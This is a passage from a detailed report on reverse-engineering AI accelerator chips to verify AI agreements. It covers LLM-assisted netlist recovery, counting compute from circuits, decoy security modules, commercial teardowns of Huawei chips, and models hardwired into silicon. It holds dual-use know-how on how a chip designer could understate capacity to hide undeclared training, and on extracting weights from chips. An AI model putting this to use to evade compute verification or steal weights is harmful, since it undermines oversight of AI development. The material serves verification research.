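Multipliers are especially hard for solvers, so Tang and colleagues combine the two approaches. One of their test circuits adds up 13 products and has 830 input bits. They made a copy of it, changing only the final addition, which they rearranged into plain adders. They then used a solver to prove that the original matched the copy, and algebra to prove that the copy matched the recovered code.

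In this way they recovered readable code for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest and proved it correct. Two earlier tools had managed 23 and 26. A language model chose which tests to run and revised the code when a check failed. In one circuit, its tests showed that a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The circuit was therefore storing the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and the proof succeeded once the model corrected the code.

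Nobody knows how long such proofs take in the worst case. The widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the time needed for the hardest logic problems grows exponentially with their size. Two papers disproved it in October 2026, although Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider a weaker hypothesis still plausible. The result does not help chip analysts yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Whether a solver succeeds on a real circuit depends largely on how the circuit is built.

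None of the 30 contest netlists has storage. A circuit with storage can respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs. If every flip-flop has a known counterpart in the circuit being compared, the analyst can treat the stored bits as extra inputs and their next values as extra outputs, then check a single clock cycle. Otherwise the proof has to cover every possible sequence of inputs, which is usually much harder.

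### From modules to an algorithm

Klix and colleagues assigned 83% of the gates in the iPhone netlist to modules but still could not work out the control logic. To observe it in operation, they placed a small circuit board between the FPGA and the phone, recorded the signals passing in and out, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist.

The simulation showed that four units did almost all the arithmetic. Each multiplied two numbers and added the result to a running total, as the circuits in an accelerator's matrix unit do. The team traced where the numbers in every operation came from, at first by hand over many weeks. They turned the resulting equations into a Python program and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded outputs.

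They later automated the tracing, which cut it from weeks to days. Their software takes the control signals from the recording but keeps the data as symbols. A step in which the chip multiplies 3 by 5 becomes "multiply this sensor reading by that stored constant", which holds for other readings too.

But a recording captures only what the chip did at the time. That was enough to learn how the home button works, but it would not let a verifier rule out a function that the chip performs only under rare conditions.

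The team also needed help with the interpretation, so they gave the Python program to a signal-processing expert, who recognised a series of filters and a controller that keeps the motor to its intended movement. Apple's design was secret, so the researchers could not check this against the original. They instead repeated the exercise on a public signal-processing design of 1,044 gates. The software assigned over 95% of the gates to modules. Without knowing what the design was, an expert drew a diagram that largely matched the official one. The whole analysis took a few days, compared with months for the iPhone.

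### Giving the netlist to language models

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, found that giving a language model the whole netlist and asking for readable code seldom works, so they built LOCA, which divides the task. LOCA groups related flip-flops and collects, for each group, all the gates that determine its next values. Separate agents rewrite these pieces as short code, and a formal checker tests whether each piece is equivalent to its gates. If they differ, the checker returns an input that shows the difference, and the agent can try again. More agents then combine and simplify the pieces, and the checker compares the finished code with the original netlist.

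Code that merely copies the netlist is provably equivalent to it but no easier to read, so Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if the code was equivalent and also eliminated more than 60% of the netlist's basic logic operations. For instance, a counter written as "count + 1" replaces a chain of XOR and AND gates.

The researchers tested LOCA and whole-netlist prompting with three models on various circuits, for a total of 21 model-circuit pairs. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 pairs, and whole-netlist prompting on six. Across all attempts, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs and the standard whole-netlist prompt in 7 of 152. A LOCA run uses many model calls, so the researchers also gave a single agent the same checker and a comparable budget. On seven circuits, this agent succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions, while LOCA with the same model succeeded in 62 of 70 runs.

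The researchers tried several other ways of dividing the netlist on two circuits, and none led to a recovery, so smaller pieces alone do not explain the difference. They think LOCA works because it keeps everything that determines a group's next values in one piece. LOCA can also fail on small circuits, as two of the four pairs on which it failed involved the same 111-gate controller.

Some of the apparent success of whole-netlist prompting may come from memorised public code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a public serial controller in four of five attempts, but when the researchers changed the controller's behaviour in four places, the model only copied the gates. LOCA recovered the changed version in all three runs with a weaker model. Accelerator designs are generally secret, so a method that depends on memorised code would be of little use on them.

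The circuits are tiny compared with an accelerator:

| Circuit | Gates |
|---|---|
| Smallest in LOCA's main comparison | 43 |
| Largest recovered in the main comparison | 1,648 |
| Largest recovered by the final version of LOCA (1 of 4 runs) | 4,909 |
| iPhone 7 FPGA, analysed by Klix and colleagues | 5,046 |
| Largest recovered by an earlier version of LOCA (1 of 2 runs) | 20,794 |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU, assuming four transistors per gate, as in a simple two-input gate | about 84 billion |

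By this rough count, the Rubin GPU is about four million times the size of the largest circuit LOCA has recovered. Model costs for a typical run on the 1,648-gate circuit, a small processor, were $5.89. If costs grew in proportion to the number of gates, the Rubin GPU would cost about $300 million, which a large government could afford. The final proofs are a more serious obstacle because they cover the whole design at once. Efe and colleagues say these proofs limit the size of circuit LOCA can handle.

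In an example closer to AI hardware, Zhou and colleagues designed a circuit of about 1,900 gates that computes softmax, which turns a neural network's scores into probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout file, without names, and produced readable code in under ten minutes. While doing so, it found wires that nothing drove, identified a metal layer it had missed and corrected its netlist. The code matched the original over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the two are equivalent.

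Their other tests show that an agent can do well without understanding the circuit. GPT-6.1-sol was given a specification and a netlist with eight planted defects, and had to write tests that exposed the defects. With one version of the instructions, it spent 33% of its actions analysing the netlist and passed in six of nine valid runs. With another, it spent 2% and passed in three of five. Instead, it built a model from the specification and compared the model with the netlist in simulation. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it finds only those that the tests trigger. In 26 of the 29 valid runs where agents failed this kind of task, they missed at least one of ten hidden defective versions of the circuit.

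### Errors and experts

According to Karadağ and colleagues, nearly all these methods assume an error-free netlist, which microscope images do not provide. Even the iPhone netlist, which came from a bitstream, had 36 wires with a missing source or destination. Klix and colleagues could repair them only after they understood the surrounding circuits. LOCA has so far had easier inputs, because Efe and colleagues produced its netlists with synthesis software.

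An error in the netlist also makes a failed equivalence check hard to interpret. The checker produces an input for which the two circuits give different outputs, but that doesn't show whether the cause is the chip itself, a mistake in recovering the netlist, or a wrong guess about what the circuit does. To find out, the analyst has to re-examine the images and perhaps examine another copy of the chip.

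In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues also criticise other assumptions. Some methods require modules that have already been separated perfectly. Others have been tested only on arithmetic circuits, or on netlists that synthesis software had not optimised. Many have thresholds that need adjusting by hand for each design. The researchers recommend testing on large, optimised netlists with realistic errors added. They also tried to reproduce the main results of 18 papers, from all areas of hardware reverse engineering, that had working tools and testable claims, and succeeded with seven.

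Most research concerns the first two steps, sorting gates and recognising modules. For interpretation, the survey found only manual analysis by experts. The iPhone chip performed one function, and a single signal-processing expert could explain it. An accelerator also contains memory controllers, network links and security processors, and a verifier would need experts on each who could notice when something does not belong.

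## What the netlist of an AI accelerator would show

Even a complete and correct netlist, with experts to interpret every part of it, would answer only some of a verifier's questions about an accelerator. Manufacturing permanently fixes some of the chip's properties, but the maker, the owner or the software sets the others later, and some of those change from moment to moment.

### Fixed in silicon or set later

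The arithmetic units are fixed. A netlist includes every multiplier, so an analyst can count them, and the wires leading into each one show how long a number it accepts. On-chip memory is fixed too. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe Google's first TPU, which has been at work in the company's data centres since 2015. Its matrix unit feeds a memory for running totals, with room for 4,096 rows of 256 numbers, each 32 bits (four bytes) long. Someone who found those dimensions in the circuit could work out the capacity without Google's help:

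4,096 × 256 × 4 bytes = 4,194,304 bytes

The netlist would show the wires that connect the chip's main blocks, but how much data they carry per second also depends on the clock, the signal that sets the pace of the circuit. In the TPU, these blocks exchange data over paths 256 bytes wide, or 2,048 wires at one wire per bit.

| Property | What a complete netlist shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
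| Arithmetic units | How many there are and which number formats they accept | How many are active |
| On-chip memory | Its capacity | Its contents |
| Links to memory and other chips | How many wires each link has | How fast the link runs |
| Security module | Whether it exists and where its wires lead | Its keys and any firmware loaded later |
| Fuses | What each fuse controls | Whether the fuse has blown |
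| Programs and firmware | The processors that run them | The code itself, with one exception |

The exception is the code that a chip runs first. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn it into read-only memory on the chip. Nobody can update it there, so any flaw is permanent, as Apple has found with some of its chips. This code is also a weak point for attestation, because firmware that reports on itself could hide its own malicious parts. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier may have to delayer and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the small part that runs first.

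Later settings can also turn off part of a circuit. Huawei's Ascend 950PR accelerator comes in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower-specification variants. The variants presumably share a circuit design. If so, one netlist would describe them all, including cores that a particular chip cannot use.

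Shan and Patel timed a small program on their own chip to find out how many vector cores it could use. The program took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies running, 182 with 56 copies and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 copies suggests that 56 could run at once and the rest had to wait, which fits a chip with 56 active vector cores. A netlist could not supply that number. Any further cores that Huawei had switched off would not show up in the timing test.

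### The peak speed of Google's first TPU

An accelerator's peak speed combines fixed and later-set numbers. The matrix unit in Google's first TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-add units, or 65,536 in all. Each one performs two operations per clock cycle, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock runs at 700 MHz, or 700 million cycles per second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

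An analyst can get the first two numbers from the circuit, and therefore the 131,072 operations per cycle. The clock speed has to be measured, because it depends on settings and on how much power and cooling the owner provides. An analyst who knew how long a signal takes to pass through each gate could estimate the fastest clock the circuit would tolerate, but not the speed it actually runs at.

NVIDIA's K80 GPU, which Jouppi and colleagues compared with the TPU, normally ran at 560 MHz, but a software driver could raise that to 875 MHz. Google left this mode off because the extra heat would have forced it to put fewer GPUs in each server. Each K80 die therefore had a peak of 2.8 trillion operations per second instead of the roughly 4.4 trillion that the same circuit could reach at the higher speed.

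The number format matters as well. The figure of 92 trillion is for 8-bit numbers. The TPU runs at half speed if one of the two numbers in each multiplication has 16 bits, and at a quarter of its speed if both do. Arithmetic suggests why. A 16-bit number consists of a high part and a low part of eight bits each, so it equals 256*a*₁ + *a*₀. Multiplying two such numbers gives

(256*a*₁ + *a*₀)(256*b*₁ + *b*₀) = 65,536*a*₁*b*₁ + 256(*a*₁*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁) + *a*₀*b*₀

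which takes four 8-bit multiplications. The same chip therefore has a peak of 92, 46 or 23 trillion operations per second, and a rule that limits operations has to specify the format. It would also be wrong to conclude from a netlist with only 8-bit multipliers that a chip cannot do 16-bit work, since it can do it slowly.

### Accounting for computing power

Peak speed matters to a verifier if an agreement limits how many operations an operator may use to train a model. The verifier can add up the operations in all the jobs the operator declares and compare the total with what the chips could have done over the same period. A large gap would suggest an undeclared job.

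Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest designer could undermine this method by stating false specifications. If Google had disclosed only half of the TPU's multiply-add units, a declared job that appeared to fill the chip would leave 46 trillion operations per second for undeclared work.

They propose two checks. The verifier could compare the new chip with a known one, which gives an approximate answer. For a precise answer, the verifier would delayer and scan some of the chips to find how many operations each can perform per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

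Timing a test program shows only that the chip can do at least as much as it did in the test, and a prover who wants the chip to look weak can slow it down beforehand. The circuit determines the maximum number of operations per cycle, which no setting can raise. This maximum is reliable only if the analyst has examined every die in the package completely, since extra arithmetic units could be anywhere.

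Counting also works fairly well when the netlist contains errors. If dust has joined two wires in one multiplier, a verifier can compare it with the 65,535 other copies to see what it should look like. The matrix unit is easy to find because it takes up about a quarter of the TPU's die. A verifier could probably confirm an accelerator's performance with a netlist that would be far too poor for a security analysis.

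### Capability and use

Confirming a chip's peak speed does not reveal what the chip was used for. If one of two identical TPUs spent a year translating text and the other spent it playing Go, their netlists would still be the same, so no analysis of the netlists could determine which chip did which job. The first-generation TPU receives both its program and its weights from outside the chip. The host server sends it instructions, of which there are only about a dozen kinds, because the TPU does not fetch its own.

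Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications that represented 95% of the neural-network work on TPUs in Google's data centres. The applications included parts of Google's search ranking and translation systems, as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. All six ran on the same circuit, but at very different speeds.

Much of the difference came from memory. The TPU could load about 34 billion 8-bit weights per second. One application used each weight for 200 multiply-adds before the chip replaced it, which limited its speed to

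34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations per second

even though the matrix unit could do 92 trillion. The same calculation gives a limit for each of the others, up to the chip's peak.

| Application | Multiply-adds per weight loaded | Limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 1 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected network 2 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
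| Recurrent network 1 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Recurrent network 2 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional network 2 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The second convolutional network fell so far short of its limit because it used the matrix unit less than half of the time, and during that time only about half of the multiply-add units held useful weights. Google had the chip's complete design but still needed on-chip counters to find this out. The counters for the matrix unit left about 19% of the time unexplained.

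A chip's design is more informative to someone who also knows the program it runs. Google's engineers built a performance model of the TPU, and its results for the six applications differed from the counters by 8% on average. A verifier who knew the circuit and the declared program could similarly estimate how long the job should take. If the prover reported that it took three times as long, the verifier could ask why. But this check depends on the prover declaring a program first, and a different program could take the same time.

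Power use is another possible clue, though a weak one on this chip. At 10% of full load on one application, the TPU drew 88% of its full-load power, so measuring its power use would barely have distinguished a busy chip from a nearly idle one. Google had designed the chip in a hurry and left out many energy-saving features. In the same test, the K80 drew 66% and an ordinary Intel server processor drew 56%.

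Evidence of use therefore has to come from other sources, such as logs, devices that record the traffic between chips, or people who work in the data centre. A netlist can make some of that evidence more credible. If a chip counts its own operations, the netlist shows which events advance the counter and whether anything can reset it. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and that can never go down. A verifier would still have to read the counter on a working chip, and would have good reason to believe the reading only if the counter's circuit was sound.

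### Security modules and decoys

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on a root of trust, a small module inside the chip that checks the rest of the system and signs reports about it. Open-source designs exist, so a verifier could study one in advance and look for it in the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that finding it would not be enough, because the module might be a decoy that does not do its job for the rest of the chip.

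A single gate can make the difference. Suppose the module checks the signature on the main processor's firmware and a gate like this one controls whether the processor starts:

```
AND   g1    in: signature_ok, start_request    out: start
```

The processor starts only if somebody has requested it and the signature is valid. If *start* came directly from *start_request*, the module could still match its published design exactly and check every signature correctly, but the processor would start even if the signature was invalid.

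An analyst can rule this out only by following the module's wires into the control logic around it, which Klix and colleagues found the hardest part of the iPhone netlist to read. Baker and colleagues suggest getting results sooner by scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, but a scan of the module alone could confirm only what is inside it, not what depends on it. Errors also matter more here than in counting multipliers, because the module doesn't have 65,535 other copies to compare it with. One wrong connection in the netlist could make a working module look like a decoy, or the reverse.

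*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) studies one module of an accelerator whose design code NVIDIA has made public. The module receives requests to read or change the accelerator's configuration and forwards them to the right part. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for data, one to distinguish reading from writing, and one to indicate whether the sender expects a confirmation. That leaves no bits to identify the sender or its permissions.

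The researchers used an automated AI workflow to plan the tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 unauthorised requests and forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator. The remaining request had an address that doesn't belong to any part.

Hasan and colleagues do not conclude that chips with this accelerator are insecure. Another circuit may stop unauthorised requests before they reach the module, depending on the chip that the accelerator is built into. They had the module's readable code, which is more than any analyst recovers from silicon, but it could not show whether the rest of the chip blocks those requests. A verifier with a perfect netlist of only a security module could not tell either.

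Public research on the security of AI accelerators has concentrated on GPUs. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues report that researchers have paid much less attention to TPUs, and that specialised chips for language models, such as Groq's, remain unexplored. They also found no standard platform for testing the security of such chips. An analyst who recovered the netlist of one of these chips would find little published work on its likely weak points.

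### What commercial teardowns have found

When companies take current accelerators apart, they usually want to learn who made the parts and how, which requires much less information than a netlist. The best-known example is a teardown of hardware from Huawei, which has been on a US sanctions list for years. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had opened at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in September 2020.

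Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources because the TechInsights report was not public. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing the report, and TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had cut off the customer it suspected of passing on the chips. Huawei said that it had not produced chips through TSMC since the US rules changed.

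The teardown could show who made the die but not how it reached Huawei. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* cites sources who told Reuters that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one TechInsights found.

TechInsights later examined several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made these dies too, and that the packages contained parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. This time TechInsights said so in a public statement. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

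These findings apply to the samples and not necessarily to every Ascend chip. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips, including the Ascend series. Both accounts can be true if Huawei was also using up a stock of TSMC dies, as GMX's report suggests.

TechInsights (2025) confirmed that SK Hynix supplies the HBM in NVIDIA's B200 and found eight stacks in each package, with eight memory dies in each stack. Those 64 dies would hold 192 gigabytes at three gigabytes each. A verifier could check a claim about memory capacity this way without recovering any gates.

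Other TechInsights reports cover the GPU die itself. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) maps the die into its large functional blocks, and *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) uses electron microscopes to study the die's materials and layer structure. A floorplan might support a rough count of the arithmetic blocks, since they are large and repeat many times, but it would not show how a security module connects to the rest of the chip, because that requires tracing individual wires.

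Nobody appears to have published a full netlist of a current data-centre accelerator. The size of these chips and their technology node are obstacles. Karadağ and colleagues also point out that hardware reverse engineering has no large hobbyist community like the one for software, so public progress depends mainly on academic research. They add that unresolved legal questions make it risky for researchers to share what they recover.

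## Where the weights are stored, and when a netlist contains them

A netlist of one of today's GPUs or TPUs would not contain a model's weights, because the chip loads them from outside after the owner switches it on. Weights can also be stored in other places, and in a few of these they are part of the circuit. A netlist can contain weights that the factory builds into transistors and wires, but if weights are written into a memory later, it contains only the memory.

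### Weights that arrive after manufacture

Accelerators with HBM keep the weights in separate memory dies. Some companies put them closer to the arithmetic, as in chips from Groq and Cerebras that load a model's weights into on-chip SRAM before they start work (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*). The weights are then on the same die as the multipliers, but still not in the netlist. An SRAM cell is a small loop of transistors, and its transistors and wires are the same whether it holds a 0 or a 1. Like HBM, SRAM also loses its contents without power, so the weights are gone before an analyst removes the first layer.

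Whether an FPGA's netlist contains the weights depends on the design. If the FPGA fetches its weights from outside while it runs, neither the bitstream nor the netlist recovered from it would include them. For a small model, the designer can instead write the weights into the bitstream, as fixed numbers in the logic or as the starting contents of memory blocks. A full recovery from the bitstream would then yield the weights as well. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so taking one apart would yield neither the design nor the weights.

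Flash memory keeps its contents without power by trapping electric charge. Memristors, which are still mostly a research technology for AI, do it with resistance. A voltage pulse changes a memristor's resistance, and the new value remains after the power goes off. Designers arrange memristors in a grid called a crossbar array, with one at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire. If *v* is the voltage on a row and *g* is the memristor's conductance (how easily it lets current through), the current through that memristor is *gv*. The currents add up along the column:

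current = *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + *g*₃*v*₃ + …

A memristive crossbar array stores a neural network's weights as conductances and computes a weighted sum in one step, without moving the weights. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, warn that the weights' persistence in the array could expose a model to copying, and they simulated two protections. Their largest simulated array had 256 rows and 128 columns, or 32,768 memristors, which held preset values rather than a trained model. At one memristor per weight, a language model with 8 billion weights would fill about 244,000 such arrays.

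A netlist of a crossbar array would show a memristor at every crossing but not its conductance. Similarly, a netlist of flash memory includes each cell but not the charge in it. Both kinds of memory can hold a complete model in a chip that has been without power for months, but the netlist can't be used to identify the model.

### Weights built into the circuit

For one-bit numbers, an AND gate is a multiplier, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1:

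```
AND   g1    in: w, x    out: y
```

On a general-purpose chip, *w* is a wire from a memory, and the gate is the same whatever the weight is. If the designer fixes *w* at 1, *y* always equals *x*, so synthesis software removes the gate and connects *x* directly to *y*. If the designer fixes *w* at 0, *y* is always 0, and the software removes the connection to *x* as well. A netlist of the resulting circuit records the weight as the presence or absence of a wire between *x* and *y*.

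Larger weights work similarly. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, as when 101 (five) becomes 1010 (ten), so a circuit can multiply by 2 with wires alone. Multiplying by 3 takes one adder, since 3*x* = 2*x* + *x*. According to Liu and colleagues, a circuit that multiplies by a fixed four-bit number needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as one that can multiply by any four-bit number.

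The older way to build numbers into a chip is mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are permanently set during manufacture by the masks that print the chip. *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows a vintage example under a microscope. Wherever the ROM holds a 1, the insulation has a thin spot that lets the metal above act as a transistor's gate. Elsewhere the insulation is too thick to form a working transistor.

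Whether a netlist includes a ROM's contents depends on how detailed the netlist is. A netlist that records individual transistors and their connections will normally include the contents. One that treats the ROM as a single block, with address wires going in and data wires coming out, gives the ROM's size but not the numbers stored in it.

| Where the weights are | Without power | Whether a recovered netlist contains them |
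|---|---|---|
| HBM beside a GPU or TPU | Lost | No |
| On-chip SRAM | Lost | No |
| FPGA, weights loaded while it runs | Usually lost | No |
| FPGA, weights in the bitstream | Lost from the chip, kept in the file | Yes, if it comes from the bitstream |
| Flash or memristors | Kept | No |
| Mask ROM | Kept | Yes, if it describes individual transistors |
| Fixed multipliers or wiring | Kept | Yes |

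### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026 the Toronto start-up Taalas announced HC1, a chip that contains one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator that cannot run any other model. TSMC makes HC1 on a 6 nm process. The die measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that chip-making machines can print in one piece, and has about 53 billion transistors.

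A GPU spends much of its time and power fetching weights, which HC1 doesn't need to do. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user, and heise online got almost 16,000 when it tried the company's public chatbot. For the same model, heise online reports 1,936 tokens per second for Cerebras's hardware and, based on NVIDIA's figures, around 230 for NVIDIA's H200 GPU.

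The Taalas chip stores its weights in a form of mask ROM. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and also do the multiplication. He calls this a clever trick that the company does not want to broadcast. Counting all its transistors, the chip has fewer than seven per weight. Liu and colleagues estimate that a more conventional circuit, which multiplies by a fixed weight and adds the result to a total, takes more than 200 transistors.

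Taalas puts a different model on the chip by changing two metal layers and keeping the rest. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip has more than 100 layers in total. The Next Platform reports that a customer can go from a file of weights to working cards in two months.

If two models differ only in two layers of metal, the difference between them must be in the wiring. A complete netlist of HC1 would therefore contain the weights. But the weights might not be readable, because a connection represents part of a number under a scheme that Taalas has not published. Public accounts of the scheme are also not fully consistent. Bajic describes four bits per transistor, while Taalas says HC1 combines three-bit and six-bit weights.

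Those weights are rounded versions of Meta's. Three bits allow only eight values, so many weights that differed in the original are equal on the chip. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor who worked on this compression, calls the compression very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and says it clearly affects the model's quality. Taalas plans to use a standard four-bit format in its second generation, HC2.

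HC1 also has SRAM, which holds the text of the current conversation in processed form and can store small adjustments to the model, called low-rank adapters. A netlist would include none of this data.

Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1, so nobody needs to take the chip apart to obtain them. Taalas says it picked this model partly because the published weights let it start work without much organisational effort. A company that runs a closed model on GPUs can remove the weights from a chip by switching it off. If it built the weights into chips instead, every chip it lost, sold or scrapped would still contain them.

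The Next Platform says it is easy to imagine Anthropic and OpenAI ordering such chips for their own models. Taalas expects about 20 billion weights to fit on one HC2, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips, each with a different part of the model and its own version of the two layers. A verifier would have to examine the circuits on all of them to find out what the system contained.

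AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, and according to 박 (2026) it completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. In such a system, one model might be fixed in silicon while software determines what the GPUs next to it load.

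### The cost of masks

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, propose the Hardwired-Neuron Language Processing Unit, a design for a much larger model, GPT-oss 120B. OpenAI has published the weights of this model too. The paper's results come from detailed layouts, not a manufactured chip.

They start with the reason why nobody had done this before. With a separate fixed multiplier and adder for every weight, at 200 transistors each, the model would need

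120 billion × 200 = 24 trillion transistors

A dense 5 nm process fits about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so the circuits would cover roughly 174,000 square millimetres, an area equal to more than 200 chips of the largest size. Liu and colleagues allow slightly more than 200 transistors and arrive at 176,000 square millimetres.

Each of these 200 chips would hold different weights and therefore need its own full set of masks, whereas 200 GPUs share one set. At about $30 million per set, the masks alone would cost over $6 billion. The buyer would have to pay much of that again for the next version of the model.

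Their solution is to move the weights out of the transistors and into the wires. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so in a sum with thousands of terms the same weights occur again and again. The circuit can add up all the inputs that share a weight and multiply once. With five inputs and two different weights, for example,

3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + 2*x*₄ + 3*x*₅ = 3(*x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₅) + 2(*x*₂ + *x*₄)

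which takes two multiplications instead of five. In GPT-oss 120B, a typical sum has 2,880 inputs, and the circuit needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

The additions become simpler too, because the inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, lowest first, and the circuit only has to count the 1s at each step. If *x*₁, *x*₃ and *x*₅ are 5, 3 and 1, or 101, 011 and 001 in binary, the circuit counts three 1s in the lowest place, one in the middle and one in the highest. The inputs' sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 9.

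The model's weights then determine only which group each input wire connects to. To change the weight of *x*₁ from 3 to 2, the designer connects *x*₁ to the other group and changes nothing else. The counters and multipliers can be identical on every chip, with the weights confined to a few of the upper metal layers.

This saves money in two ways. The arithmetic takes up about a fifteenth of the area, so the whole model fits on 16 chips. The chips can also share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the masks for extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns and cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Sharing cuts the cost of the 16 mask sets by 86.5%. Together, the two savings reduce the cost of masks by a factor of 112.

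| Design | Chips with different weights | Approximate cost of masks |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier for every weight | More than 200 | Over $6 billion |
| Weights in the wiring, separate masks for each chip | 16 | $480 million |
| Weights in the wiring, shared masks | 16 | $65 million |
| New weights for the last design | 16 | $37 million |

Liu and colleagues estimate that, including the other development costs, the first version would cost $184 million and each later set of weights $44.3 million. They calculate that over three years the system would do 12.65 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100 GPUs, or 8.57 times as much if the owner replaced the weights every year.

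These prices matter to a verifier because they determine how common hardwired chips might become. A chip that takes two months to make and can't be updated is of little use to a company that releases a new model every few months. It makes more sense for a model that a company expects to run unchanged for a year or more. Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having customised chips made for it in reasonable numbers.

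### A model compared with a cryptographic key

People who protect chips against reverse engineering have usually been concerned with secrets smaller than model weights. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Its entry CWE-1278, *Missing Protection Against Hardware Reverse Engineering Using Integrated Circuit (IC) Imaging Techniques*, warns that someone who can image the inside of a chip may recover information stored in the netlist or in memory that keeps its data without power. The entry lists secret keys, device identifiers, proprietary code and circuit designs as targets, but not model weights.

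The entry's example is a secret key in read-only memory. The key is part of the design, so it is the same in every copy of the chip, and anyone who recovers it from one copy has it for all of them. The same is true of a hardwired model, but not of the identity key in an H100, because every GPU has its own.

The most obvious difference between a key and a model is size. A typical key has 256 bits. With 8 billion weights of three to six bits each, Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 has between

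8 billion × 3 = 24 billion bits

and

8 billion × 6 = 48 billion bits

which is 94 million to 188 million times as much.

A key also has to be correct in every bit to decrypt anything, but a model can lose a great deal of precision and still work, though less well, as HC1 demonstrates. *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024), a survey of attempts to copy neural networks from hardware, therefore distinguishes exact copies from approximate ones that only imitate the original's behaviour. Potluri and Koushanfar regard the relationship between a copy's accuracy and the effort put into it as an open problem.

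A model is valuable in itself, while a key is worth only as much as what it protects, and anyone can generate a new key in an instant. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) notes that developing a model can take a private data set, powerful computers and special training methods. Potluri and Koushanfar quote an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

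MITRE advises designers to choose storage that makes extracting a secret cost more than the secret is worth. For a valuable model, extraction would have to be very expensive. The entry also ranks mask ROM as easier to read than memory that the manufacturer writes once after production. Such rankings can go out of date. One common form of write-once memory uses antifuses, and Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues showed in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that it was less secure than its vendors had claimed.

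It is hard to say how much size, compression or Taalas's secret encoding would protect a closed model in practice. The Next Platform reports that Taalas keeps the encoding secret to protect its invention from competitors, and doesn't describe the secrecy as a defence for customers' weights. At least the compression keeps the original, more precise weights off the chip.

### Theft from running chips

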